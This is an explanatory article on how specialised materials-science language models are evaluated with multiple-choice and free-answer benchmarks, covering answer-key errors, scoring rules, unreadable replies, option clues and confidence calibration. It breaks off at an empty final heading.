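# Checking specialised language models on materials-science multiple-choice questions: correct answers, hedging and unsupported claims

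## Specialised models, exam questions and the ways an answer can fail

Materials science studies how the composition and processing of metals, ceramics, polymers and other solids determine their structure and properties. Since about 2023, researchers in the field have used large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to search the literature, answer questions and suggest experiments. Some use a general-purpose model, which has not been trained further for a single field. Others make a specialised model by training an existing one on materials-science papers or questions. Researchers often test whether the extra training helped by counting the model's correct answers on a multiple-choice exam. The count is easy to produce and compare, but it doesn't measure how sure a reply sounds or what reason it gives, which make up most of what a materials scientist would read.

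### From a base model to a specialised one

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a text, it assigns each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "smaller grains make a metal", the token "stronger" should get a high probability. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Lei, Docherty and Cooper (2024) explain in *Materials science in the era of large language models* that the program can always pick the most likely token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same exam question can get different replies on different runs.

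In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. They maximise the sum of log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where yₜ is the token at position t. This sum does not measure truth, so a false sentence can score well if it reads like one from a paper. Developers then train the model on sample conversations and on human preferences between replies, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Lei and colleagues point out that none of these stages explicitly minimises factual errors. Human raters would mark down a claim that the sky is green, but most would miss a confusion of ferromagnets with ferrimagnets, two different classes of magnetic material, in otherwise fluent text. Developers have since added training that rewards correct final answers to problems a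 program can check. This reward depends on the final answer and does not by itself test each statement in the explanation.

The base model is the model just before the specialised training under test, including any earlier training. In *BioinspiredLLM*, Luu and Buehler (2023) present a model specialised in the mechanics of biological materials such as bone, shell and hoof. They built its main version on Orca-2-13b, which Microsoft had made by training Meta's Llama 2 further for reasoning. The base model is therefore Orca 2. A comparison with Llama 2 would attribute any gains from Microsoft's training to the training on materials papers.

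One way to specialise a model is continued pretraining, which resumes the next-token training on text from the field. Mishra, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Large Language Models for Materials Research*, made their LLaMat models this way. They started from Meta's LLaMA models and trained them on a large collection of materials papers and on crystallographic data, which record how atoms sit in a crystal. This method doesn't require anyone to write questions or label data. The model learns the vocabulary and notation of the papers and the regularities in what they report, but it can also learn their style. When Luu and Buehler trained a version on raw article text, it produced phrases such as "In our previous study" and referred to figures that did not exist.

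In fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, each example consists of a prompt and the reply the developers want. The training raises the probability of each token of the reply, given the prompt. Experts can write such pairs, but a language model is cheaper. Luu and Buehler split more than a thousand articles into chunks. For each chunk, they had Llama 2 write a short question that the chunk would answer, then summarise how the chunk answered it. The question and summary became one training pair. The specialised model therefore learned from a paraphrase of the literature, including any mistakes the paraphrase introduced. The prompt also told Llama 2 to leave out mathematics, equations and numbers, so pairs that follow this instruction give no practice in the calculations an engineering exam may include.

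Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026), in *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*, describe fine-tuning as a step that may follow continued pretraining on text from the field. They contrast both with prompting, in which the user adds instructions, examples or passages from papers to the question. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it does not turn a general-purpose model into a specialised one.

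Changing every weight is expensive, and it risks what researchers call catastrophic forgetting, the loss of general abilities during narrow training. Many groups therefore train low-rank adapters, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Inside the network, a matrix of weights W₀ turns an input vector x into W₀x. The method freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output becomes

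W₀x + BAx.

Training changes only B and A. The rank limits how complex a change they can represent. Suppose W₀ is a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, with about 151 million weights. At rank 4, B is 12,288 × 4 and A is 4 × 12,288, so together they hold 98,304 numbers, less than 0.1% as many as W₀.

B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when its specialised training begins. Afterwards the developers can add BA into W₀ without slowing the model down. They can also subtract it to restore the base model, which lets them test the same network on the same questions with and without the specialised training. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) applied this training method to every model in its comparison whose weights are open to download.

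### The parts of a multiple-choice question

*Introduction to concept inventories for medical physics education* (Cetnar, Besemer and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard names that test designers use for the parts of a question. The stem poses the problem, and the options are the possible answers. The key, or answer key, is the option counted as correct (some tests allow more than one), and the distractors are wrong options that look plausible. A distractor that nobody would choose serves no purpose. Cetnar and colleagues recommend interviewing students first and building the distractors from the misconceptions that come up.

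The following question, made up for illustration, shows the parts.

> Processing refines the grains of a copper alloy from 10 micrometres to 1 micrometre. The alloy's Hall–Petch coefficient is 0.071 MPa m^0.5. By how much does its yield strength rise?
>
> A: about 5 MPa
> B: about 49 MPa
> C: about 155 MPa
> D: it falls

Grains are the small crystals that make up a piece of metal. Yield strength is the stress at which the metal begins to deform permanently, given here in megapascals (MPa). According to the Hall–Petch relation, a metal gets stronger as its grains get smaller, because grain boundaries obstruct dislocations, the moving defects through which a crystal deforms. The formula is σ = σ₀ + k/√d, where σ is the yield strength, σ₀ and k are constants of the material, and d is the average grain diameter.

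The question asks for a difference, so σ₀ drops out. A diameter of 10 micrometres is 0.00001 metres, and 1/√d is then about 316 m^-0.5. At 1 micrometre it is 1000 m^-0.5. The rise in strength is

0.071 × (1000 − 316) = 49 MPa,

and the key is B.

Each distractor reflects a particular mistake. Someone who misread the grain sizes as a hundred times larger (1 millimetre refined to 0.1 millimetre) would get 5 MPa. Someone who took them to be ten times too small would get 154 MPa and choose C. Option D is based on a real effect. In many metals, the strengthening stops, and may reverse, once the grains shrink to around 10 nanometres, but that is a hundred times smaller than the grains in the question.

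Sundaram and colleagues list the Hall–Petch relation as an example of materials knowledge, which they distinguish from materials data. A single strength measurement is data, while the relation condenses many such measurements into a rule that predicts new ones. A reply that uses the relation properly therefore gives the reader more than the letter of an answer option.

### Seven replies

A language model rarely returns only a letter. Here are seven replies that the question might draw.

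| | Reply | Choice | Confidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "B: 0.071 × (1000 − 316) = 49 MPa." | right | plain statement | correct and sufficient |
| 2 | "Certainly B." | right | certain | none |
| 3 | "Probably B, though the relation fails for very small grains." | right | hedged | true, but no bearing at 1 micrometre |
| 4 | "B or C." | two options, one of them right | undecided | none |
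| 5 | "B, because an iron carbide film forms at the grain boundaries." | right | plain statement | invented |
| 6 | "Certainly C." | wrong | certain | none |
| 7 | "I cannot tell which option is right." | none | not applicable | none |

A plain accuracy score compares the chosen letter with the key, gives one point for a match and averages over the questions. Replies 1, 2 and 5 each get the point, as does reply 3 if the scoring program can extract the letter from the sentence. Replies 6 and 7 both get nothing, although one is a confident error and the other an abstention, a reply that declines to choose. The score for reply 4 depends on the scoring rule.

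Science teachers have long had the same problem with students. Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott (2015), in *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students' Misconceptions*, explain that an ordinary multiple-choice test cannot separate right answers based on correct reasoning from those based on incorrect reasoning. Physics educators call the latter false positives. One remedy is the two-tier test, in which students pick an answer, then a reason from a second list, and get credit only if both are correct. *Developing a three-tier test to assess high school students' misconceptions* (2005) added a question about whether students were confident in their first two responses.

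A language model's reply needs the same three judgements, of its choice, its confidence and its explanation. The explanation is harder to judge than in a two-tier classroom test, because a student selects a reason that the examiners wrote, while a model writes its own and somebody has to read it.

The judgements have to stay separate because none of them follows from the others. Replies 2 and 5 give the same correct answer, but reply 2 gives the reader no way to check it. Reply 5 explains its answer with a fabricated mechanism, a physical or chemical cause invented to explain the answer. Iron carbide is a constituent of steel, and nothing in the stem puts iron or carbon into the copper alloy. The Hall–Petch calculation gives 49 MPa without any film.

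Fabricated mechanisms are one kind of unsupported claim, which is a statement for which the question, the cited source and the established literature give no evidence. Such a claim may still be true. Sundaram and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked simply for the fracture toughness of aluminium oxide and may reply with a plausible figure but no evidence for it. The figure might be right for some grade of the ceramic, but a reader could not tell from the reply.

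Reply 3 has a different fault, which is unnecessary hedging, or wording that weakens or qualifies an answer. Its remark about very small grains is well established, so it is not an unsupported claim, and it would be the most important part of the reply if the question were about grains of 5 nanometres. At 1 micrometre, however, it gives no reason to doubt B, and serves only as a hedge, as does the word "probably". A grader who rewarded every true caveat would reward this one, but penalising every hedge would also penalise caveats that a question needs.

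Confidence is hard to judge from one reply. "Certainly B" was right and "Certainly C" was wrong, but neither reply shows how often the model is right when it says "certainly". That is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right over many answers. In a single reply, a grader can judge how sure the model sounds and whether its reasons justify that confidence.

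The differences matter when somebody acts on a reply. If a metallurgist needs another 100 MPa of strength, refining the grains to 1 micrometre will provide about half of it. A metallurgist who trusted reply 6 would expect the refinement to be more than enough and would see no reason to check before booking time on the rolling mill. Replies 4 and 7 would cause a delay of only a few minutes, because the metallurgist would still have to do the calculation. Reply 5 gives the right figure for this alloy and change of grain size, but its explanation could mislead people who apply it to later experiments. They might look for the film under an electron microscope, or expect no gain from refining the grains of a carbon-free alloy.

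Questions that arise in a laboratory usually come without answer options or a key. Luu and Buehler give the example of a user who plans to study eucalyptus gumnuts, small woody capsules whose mechanics apparently nobody had examined, and who asks BioinspiredLLM which experiments to do. Without an answer key, the user can judge the reply only by its wording and the reasons it gives, and Luu and Buehler urge researchers to verify what the model produces.

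## The questions, the answer key and the mark for the chosen option

An accuracy score can be no more reliable than its answer key. It also depends on how evaluators convert a model's reply into a letter to compare with the key. Researchers have built keys for materials questions from official exam answers, textbook solutions, statements written by language models and experimental results, and a correct answer means something different in each case.

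### Four kinds of key

*MaScQA* (Zaki, Jayadeva and colleagues, 2023) takes its 650 questions from the Graduate Aptitude Test in Engineering, a national exam for admission to master's and doctoral courses in India, and its answer key from the official answer sheets. Of the questions, 284 are ordinary multiple choice, 70 involve matching two lists, and 68 require a calculation and offer four possible results. The other 228 require a numerical answer and offer no options, so MaScQA is only partly a multiple-choice test.

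A model that does well on MaScQA can recall and calculate what examiners expect of an engineering graduate. The format of the question still affects the score. GPT-4, the best model that Zaki and colleagues tested, solved 37% of the numerical questions without options and 59% of those with options. Guessing could account for most of that gap, because a model that can solve 37% of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest would score 37 + 63/4, or about 53%.

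Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) ruled out guessing in *MatSciBench* by offering no options. They scanned ten college textbooks, had people correct the text with a language model's help, and kept 1,340 problems whose answer is a number or a formula. One problem asks for the minimum yield strength σ of a spring steel that must store a given elastic energy per unit volume, U, without deforming permanently. The solution is σ = √(2UE), where E is the steel's stiffness. With U = 2.07 MPa and E = 207,000 MPa, the answer in the key is 926 MPa.

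The marking program accepts any number within 5% of the answer key, which here means 880 to 972 MPa. A model that left out the factor of 2 would get 655 MPa and fail. A right answer is therefore good evidence that the model did the calculation or recalled its result. However, limiting the test to numbers and formulas excludes questions about which mechanism is at work, which are much of what a materials scientist would ask.

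In *MSQA*, Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) used language models to write both the questions and the answer key. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write questions from the abstracts of 3,000 materials papers, and merged answers that three models had drafted from the papers' methods or results. GPT-4o then turned these question-answer pairs into 1,757 yes/no questions. In early attempts, the answer to most of its questions was yes, and the wording often gave the answer away. Cheung and colleagues therefore told it in advance which answer each question should have, and obtained 878 questions with the answer yes and 879 with the answer no.

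The MSQA key thus records the answer that GPT-4o had to write each question to fit, and it is correct only where the question does fit. A model that matches the key agrees with GPT-4o's reading of a paper. Random guessing would match the key half the time, so a single correct answer gives little evidence about the model.

*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four tests, bases its answer key on experiments. It has 330 multiple-choice problems, each describing a real study and asking what the researchers measured or concluded. Thirteen research groups, nine academic and four from industry or national laboratories, contributed recent work, some of it unpublished. For the rest, Chen and colleagues screened 25,182 journal articles and kept 2,186 as possible sources. Two language models checked each problem against its source. Experts in the field then judged whether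 the result mattered to their work and whether the wrong options were mistakes a competent researcher could make. Chen and colleagues fixed the key before they tested any model.

To answer such a problem correctly, a model must predict a result or interpret evidence, unless it learned the study's findings in training. A wrong answer is harder to judge than one on an exam, because experimental results sometimes contradict sound reasoning.

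| Test | Questions | Where the key comes from | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaScQA | 650 | official exam answers | options, or a number without options |
| MatSciBench | 1,340 | textbook solutions | number or formula |
| MSQA, short form | 1,757 | answers set in advance for GPT-4o to write to | yes or no |
| FrontierMat | 330 | results and conclusions of real studies | one or more options |

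MaScQA no longer separates strong models. Chen and colleagues ran it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with downloadable weights, and on a version they had specialised. The two scored 94.8% and 94.9%, a difference of less than one of the exam's 650 questions. Each missed only about 34 questions, which leaves little room for a difference to show. On FrontierMat they scored 36.7% and 55.4%, a gap of 18.7 points. That gap may not be entirely due to materials knowledge, however, because the specialised model's training included single-choice and multi-select questions.

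### What can be wrong with a key

An answer key can repeat an error in its source. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original study contains a mistaken measurement, FrontierMat's key treats it as the right answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of language models on statistics exams, identified two wrong answers in the key to an official high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One concerned which of two kinds of inference a study allowed. The key gave "neither", but the correct answer was inference to the population.

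Some of the FrontierMat values come from published plots, which can be read only to a limited precision. Chen and colleagues record that precision, about 10 MPa in one case, and keep the numerical options further apart than that. In a problem on braided carbon-fibre composites, for example, a small reading error would not change the correct answer, because the measured strength is 328 MPa, the correct option is "about 330" and the nearest distractor is "about 250".

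Measurement uncertainty can matter when an option sets a threshold. Another FrontierMat problem concerns a polyamide plastic reinforced with carbon fibres. One option states that the strength of a new version is within 10 MPa of the 223.1 MPa measured for an earlier one. The researchers measured 214.2 MPa, which is 8.9 MPa lower, so the statement is true in the answer key by a margin of 1.1 MPa. But the question gives the earlier measurement as 223.1 ± 9.9 MPa, so a repeat of the experiment could easily have made the statement false. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not select the option, and each lost half a mark.

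Some questions have more than one defensible answer. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes questions about gene activity in which "across all comparisons" could mean genes found in every comparison or genes found in any of them. The two readings give different answers, but the answer key lists only one. The same problem arises in materials science when a question asks for the main cause of an effect, because the source study may favour one cause when its data also allow others.

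Experts have rechecked several widely used tests. Gema and colleagues rechecked MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) reproduces an MMLU question that has no correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. The research organisation FutureHouse concluded in 2025 that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

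In the most recent large audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed physics questions from six tests. For four of the tests, they reviewed only the 250 questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 143 of these cases to a faulty question or answer key, 95 to faulty marking and 12 to real errors by the model.

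These figures cover only questions the model seemed to get wrong, so they set a lower limit on the share of faulty questions in the tests as a whole. At least 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam were faulty, and there may be more faults among the questions the model seemed to get right. The physicists checked all 50 questions in a test on condensed-matter theory, the physics closest to materials science, and found faults in 30. After they repaired 29 and dropped one, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%.

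These rates may not apply to MaScQA, because thousands of candidates had a reason to check its official answer key. They are a better warning for FrontierMat, which also consists of new, difficult questions that few people have tried to answer.

Comparing models' answers with the key is an easy way to decide which questions to recheck. *Beyond Accuracy* found the two wrong answers in its key by going back to the original exam whenever no model, or only one, had agreed with the key. On FrontierMat, Chen and colleagues report 129 problems that none of five general-purpose models solved. On 81 of these, at least three models gave the same wrong answer. The models may share a misconception, but a wrong key would produce the same pattern, so those 81 problems are a good place to start an audit.

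Another warning sign is that weak models do better on a question than strong ones. Chen and colleagues could check this for 177 problems, and on 73% of them, models with higher scores elsewhere tended to do better. The other 48 or so problems didn't show this pattern, but with only six models compared, chance alone would produce some of these.

Language models can help search for faulty questions, but they are unreliable judges of a question's wording. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reviews BenchMarker, a tool that checks for badly written questions, copies of questions online and options that give the answer away. When its developers applied it to twelve tests, removing the badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random did. But when language models rewrote faulty questions from one test, BenchMarker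 found new flaws in 56–68% of the revisions.

Even with a correct answer key, a score can be misleading if the questions and answers were in the model's training data. Suppose this was true of one question in ten, and the model got all of those right when it would otherwise have got half. Its score would be 5 percentage points higher without any gain in understanding. Balepur and colleagues cite an estimate that 45% of the test questions in RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, were in GPT-3's training data. The MaScQA questions and their official answers have been on public websites for years, which makes exposure likely but doesn't prove that a given model was trained on them.

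Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised MatSciBench and found none. Their method works only on models that researchers can run on their own computers, and they applied it to five small ones, so the result doesn't show whether the leading commercial systems have memorised the benchmark.

Specialised models face a further problem, because their extra training text may include the papers behind the questions. Chen and colleagues state that no FrontierMat problem, option or answer entered the training of their own model, but this does not rule out the published studies from which the problems came. A model trained on a study can recall the result it is meant to predict. Recall is useful for searching the literature, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on an experiment that nobody has run.

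### From a reply to a mark

Marking begins with finding the answer in the reply. Zaki and colleagues asked models to put their answer in a list at the end so that a program could find it. The models did not always comply, so the researchers extracted the answers by hand. Chen and colleagues ask for a last line with the word "Answer", a colon and the chosen letters. Their program reads that line, removes repeated letters and sorts the rest alphabetically. A reply without a readable answer line gets 0.

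This rule scores only the last line. If a model argues for B but then writes C by mistake, its answer is marked as C. In the earlier copper question, "Probably B, though the relation fails for very small grains" would get 0 if the model did not repeat the letter at the end, although a person reading the reply would accept B.

A reply may also have no last line because developers limit the number of tokens a model may produce, and a model that reasons at length can reach that limit before it answers. On the FrontierMat problems with several correct options, this happened to 7.6% of the replies from the unspecialised Qwen model. Chen and colleagues calculated that counting all of these replies as correct would raise the model's score on these problems by at most 7.6 points. The specialised version scored 22.2 points higher, so cut-off replies could explain at most about a third of the gap.

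Once the program has the letters, it compares them with the key. For a question with one correct option, the mark is 1 or 0. Of the FrontierMat problems, 232 have a key with several letters, and for these Chen and colleagues use the following rule:

- 1 if the chosen letters are exactly those in the key
- 0.5 if the model chose at least one letter, all of them correct, but missed others
- 0 if the model chose any wrong letter, or none at all

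One of their problems shows the rule at work. It concerns a copper alloy with added graphene oxide (a one-atom-thick form of carbon that carries oxygen) and cerium oxide particles. The alloy has a tensile strength of 276 MPa without the additive and 367 MPa with 0.3% of it. The problem withholds the strength at 0.5% and offers six statements, shortened here:

> A: The strength at 0.5% is within 25 MPa of 367 MPa.
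> B: The strength at 0.5% is above 390 MPa.
> C: Going from 0.3% to 0.5% adds more strength than going from 0 to 0.3%.
> D: The cerium oxide particles keep the graphene from clumping.
> E: Load transfer to the graphene is the main source of strength.
> F: Oxidation of the graphene oxide during manufacture helps the alloy conduct electricity.

The researchers measured 406 MPa, so B is true and A is false. C is also false, because the second step added 39 MPa and the first added 91. The study supports D and E. F reverses the chemistry, since the graphene oxide lost oxygen during manufacture. The answer key is B, D and E.

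GPT-6-Astra chose only D and scored 0.5. It used the Hall–Petch relation to work out how much the finer grains contribute to the strength. The average grain size falls from 1.55 to 0.86 micrometres, so with the same coefficient as in the earlier copper question, the gain is 0.071 × (1078 − 803), or 19.5 MPa. The study's figure is 19.4 MPa. The model declined to infer the total strength from this one contribution and rejected E as unsupported.

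That caution is defensible. The problem also gives each alloy's dislocation density, and in standard theory dislocations add strength in proportion to the square root of their density. Scaling the known gain of 91 MPa in this way predicts another 22 MPa at 0.5%, for a total of about 389 MPa. A solver who trusted this estimate would choose A and get 0, because the mark depends on whether the chosen option matches the experiment, not on the reasoning.

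Other rules would rank the same replies differently. The table compares the FrontierMat rule with a strict rule, which gives credit only for an exact match, and with a rule that counts how many of the six statements the model judged correctly. Leaving a letter out counts as judging its statement false.

| Reply | FrontierMat rule | Exact match only | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
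| B, D, E | 1 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| B, D | 0.5 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| B, D, E, F | 0 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| A, D | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| no letters | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 |

Under the FrontierMat rule, answering D alone scores higher than answering B, D, E and F. Counting correctly judged statements reverses the order and gives half marks to a model that chooses nothing. The FrontierMat rule suits a laboratory in which acting on a false statement does more harm than missing a true one, but it also rewards short answers. A single letter picked at random has a one-in-two chance of being in this key and so earns 0.25 on average. If a model gives D a probability of one and A, C and F a probability of zero, adding both B and E to its answer would gain or lose half a mark. Adding them raises the expected mark only if the probability that both are true is above one half.

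The rule does stop a model from gaining marks by selecting every option. On a problem about ceramic temperature sensors, GPT-6-Sol, another OpenAI model, selected all six statements. One put the average grain size below 10.57 micrometres and another put it above 12, so they could not both be true. A scheme that only counted correct letters would have given this reply full marks.

### Scores below chance

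A model may score low because it doesn't know the answers or because it doesn't give them in a form that the program can read. Cheung and colleagues tested three specialised models on their yes/no questions. HoneyBee, which had extra training in materials science, scored 8.82%. Mol-Instructions and LlaSMol, which had extra training in chemistry, scored 22.82% and 28.34%.

Lack of knowledge alone cannot explain these scores. A model that always answered yes would score 50%, and so, on average, would one that guessed. With 1,757 questions, a guesser's score would rarely differ from 50% by more than 2 or 3 points. If HoneyBee had given a readable answer to every question, it would have been wrong 91% of the time. Reversing its answers would then have scored 91%, which would be possible only if they carried a good deal of information about the correct ones.

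The likelier cause is the marking. The program looked for the words "YES" or "NO" in each reply, and a reply with neither could not earn the mark. The score is therefore a product:

score = (share of replies that are readable) × (share of readable replies that are right).

If the readable replies were no better than coin tosses, the second factor is 0.5, and the first follows from the score.

| Model | Score | Correct replies out of 1,757 | Readable share, if readable replies were guesses |
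|---|---|---|---|
| HoneyBee | 8.82% | 155 | 18% |
| Mol-Instructions | 22.82% | 401 | 46% |
| LlaSMol | 28.34% | 498 | 57% |

The last column depends on an assumption about how many replies were readable. HoneyBee's score would be the same if only 9% of its replies were readable and all of those were correct. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge of the subject or has it but fails to follow the instructions.

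Cheung and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low scores. The models may have adapted so closely to their specialised training data that they lost some of their ability to answer true or false, and the questions may have differed too much from that data. Other results support the first reason. LlaSMol's longer answers often contained chemical names inside the special tags used in its training. When the researchers gave HoneyBee relevant passages from the papers, its yes/no score fell from 8.82% to 0.68%, or about 12 correct replies. Extra information should help a model that only lacks knowledge, and it raised a general-purpose model's score in the same test from 53% to 65%. However, a longer prompt could make it harder for a model to keep to an answer format it already handles badly.

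Failure to follow the format is still a fault, because a user who asks a yes/no question wants a yes or a no, but it differs from ignorance and has a different remedy. An evaluator can separate the two by reporting the number of replies that could not be parsed alongside the accuracy of the rest, and by having a person read some of the unparsed replies.

Instead of reading the reply, the evaluator can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token and take the more probable word as the model's answer. Every question then gets an answer. Balepur and colleagues warn that this method and written replies can give different answers to the same question, and that the probabilities seem more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

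### Changing the options, or taking them away

Even when a model gives a readable letter that matches the key, the match may depend partly on the layout of the question. Balepur and colleagues review experiments in which scores changed when researchers reordered the options, replaced the letters with other symbols or reworded the prompt. Some models tend to choose a particular letter or position. Others seem to identify the right answer but fail to match it to its letter. These effects can be large enough to change which model scores higher.

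A simple test is to ask each question several times, with the correct option in a different position each time. For the earlier copper question, four versions would put "about 49 MPa" at A, B, C and D in turn. A model that always chooses B is right in only one of the four versions, although it would have answered the original question correctly. The evaluator can average the four marks or, more strictly, give credit only if the model is right every time. Suppose a model knows half the answers and guesses the rest independently in each version. With one version per question, it scores about 62.5%. Under the strict rule it scores about 50.2%, because a guesser gets all four versions right only once in 256 tries.

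Such tests can fail without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a case in which researchers varied the format of multiple-choice questions to see whether the scores would change. Nearly all the format changes appeared in prompts built by an older piece of software, but none appeared in the prompts that the scoring program used for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model tested this way would seem perfectly robust because it had received the same prompt each time. Evaluators should save the final prompts and check that they differ.

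*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a more drastic test, in which a small language model was trained to pick the correct option from the options alone, without seeing the question. On MMLU it got 39% right, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, it got 41%, against 10%.

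The correct options must therefore differ from the distractors in some detectable way, perhaps in length, style or precision. Even the made-up copper question contains a small clue, because three of its options are positive numbers and the fourth is "it falls". A practised test-taker might discard the fourth and guess among the other three. Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models make the problem worse, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of those in MMLU-Pro.

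The result shows that the options contain clues, but not that models use them when they can also see the question. Without the special training, the same small model still got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, more than twice the rate for guessing. The same check is worth running on materials tests, especially where the correct option comes from a paper and somebody else invented the distractors. If a model does almost as well without the question as with it, its score is a poor measure of its knowledge of materials science.

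Options also help a model that solves the problem instead of guessing. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models often worked out an answer first, looked for it among the options and tried again if it wasn't there. A model that miscalculated the strengthening of the copper alloy as 77 MPa would not find that value among the options, so it would have reason to recalculate. When a metallurgist asks the same question without options, the model can't check its answer this way.

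For this reason, Balepur and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues argue for removing the options. The model writes a short answer, and a grader compares it with the key. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching when the grader is another language model. The grading model only has to decide whether, for example, "roughly 50 MPa stronger" means the same as "about 49 MPa", without solving the question itself.

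They tested answer matching on mathematics problems, where a program can reliably establish whether a free-text answer is right. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, to measure how closely each method's marks agreed with the program's. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a small grading model. The multiple-choice version of the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve without seeing the options.

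Chandak and colleagues compared the grading models with people on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The better grading models agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. When the tested models answered without seeing the options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and several models changed places in the ranking.

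Answer matching does not correct errors in the key. A matching program with fixed rules can also reject an answer that is equivalent to the key. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, one test gave a model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same value written as √6P/18.

Some questions also don't work without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions in their two science tests because, without the options, they were too vague or had several correct answers. The made-up copper question would still work, since it asks for a number, but the FrontierMat problem on graphene and copper would not, because it asks which of six statements hold. An evaluator could instead ask for the strength at 0.5% and the main source of strength, but would then have to decide how close to 406 MPa an answer must be and which descriptions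 of load transfer to accept.

*OmniMatBench* (2026), a set of 3,171 materials problems that often involve images, grades longer answers against lists of points that experts expect. Its developers concede that these lists may undervalue sound reasoning the experts did not anticipate. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader with a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, to help flag models that do well only when another model grades them.

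## Scoring confidence, hedging and abstention

If only the chosen letter is scored, "Certainly B" and "Probably B" get the same mark. To score the difference, an evaluator must decide how to measure the model's confidence. The measure could be the model's wording, the probability it assigns to the option, or how often it repeats the answer when asked again. These measures can give different results. For example, a model may write "certainly" in all of ten runs but choose B in six and C in four.

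### Three readings of confidence

The confidence expressed in a model's output matters most in practice, because it is usually the only indication of confidence the user sees. Many evaluators ask for a percentage with each answer, because numbers are easier to score than words like "probably", which readers interpret differently.

If the developer makes next-token probabilities available, the evaluator can read those for A, B, C and D just before the model writes its letter. When a model reasons first, its working has usually determined the letter by then. If the working ends with "49 MPa" and that is option B, the model will give B a probability of nearly 100%, whether or not the working was sound. The probability then shows how firmly the letter follows from the working, but is little evidence of whether the working is sound.

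To measure repetition, the evaluator asks the same question in several separate conversations. Suppose ten runs give B seven times, C twice and D once. Researchers often summarise such a spread as an entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i. With natural logarithms, this example has an entropy of 0.80. Ten identical answers give 0 and ten different ones give 2.30.

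How often a model repeats an answer also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a model answers with a single letter and gives B a probability of 60% and C 40%, it chooses B in about 60% of runs at a temperature of 1 and 98% of runs at 0.1, although its weights and original probabilities are the same. Ten matching answers at a low temperature are therefore weak evidence of confidence.

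### Calibration and the Brier score

Each of these readings can provide a number to compare with results. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. If a model's stated confidence is 95% on each of 100 questions and it gets 70 right, its confidence is 25 percentage points too high.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the outcomes. For each answer, the evaluator takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the scores are:

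- always stating 95%: 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27
- always stating 70%: 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21

More generally, a model that is right with frequency q and always states p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) depends only on the accuracy q, and (p − q)² is the penalty for stating a confidence p that differs from q. That penalty is zero only when p equals q, so a model cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

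A calibrated model may still be of little help. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 70% confidence every time, the user can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. Suppose a second model also gets 70 right, but states 90% confidence on 60 questions and 40% on the other 40. It gets 54 of the 60 right and 16 of the 40, so it is equally well calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the first model (lower is better). A metallurgist could use the 60 high-confidence answers, expecting about six errors, and check the other 40.

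Accuracy also affects the Brier score. A model that always states 100% confidence and is right 95% of the time scores 0.05, better than any of these, although it is overconfident. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy at each confidence level alongside the Brier score.

### What one correct answer can show

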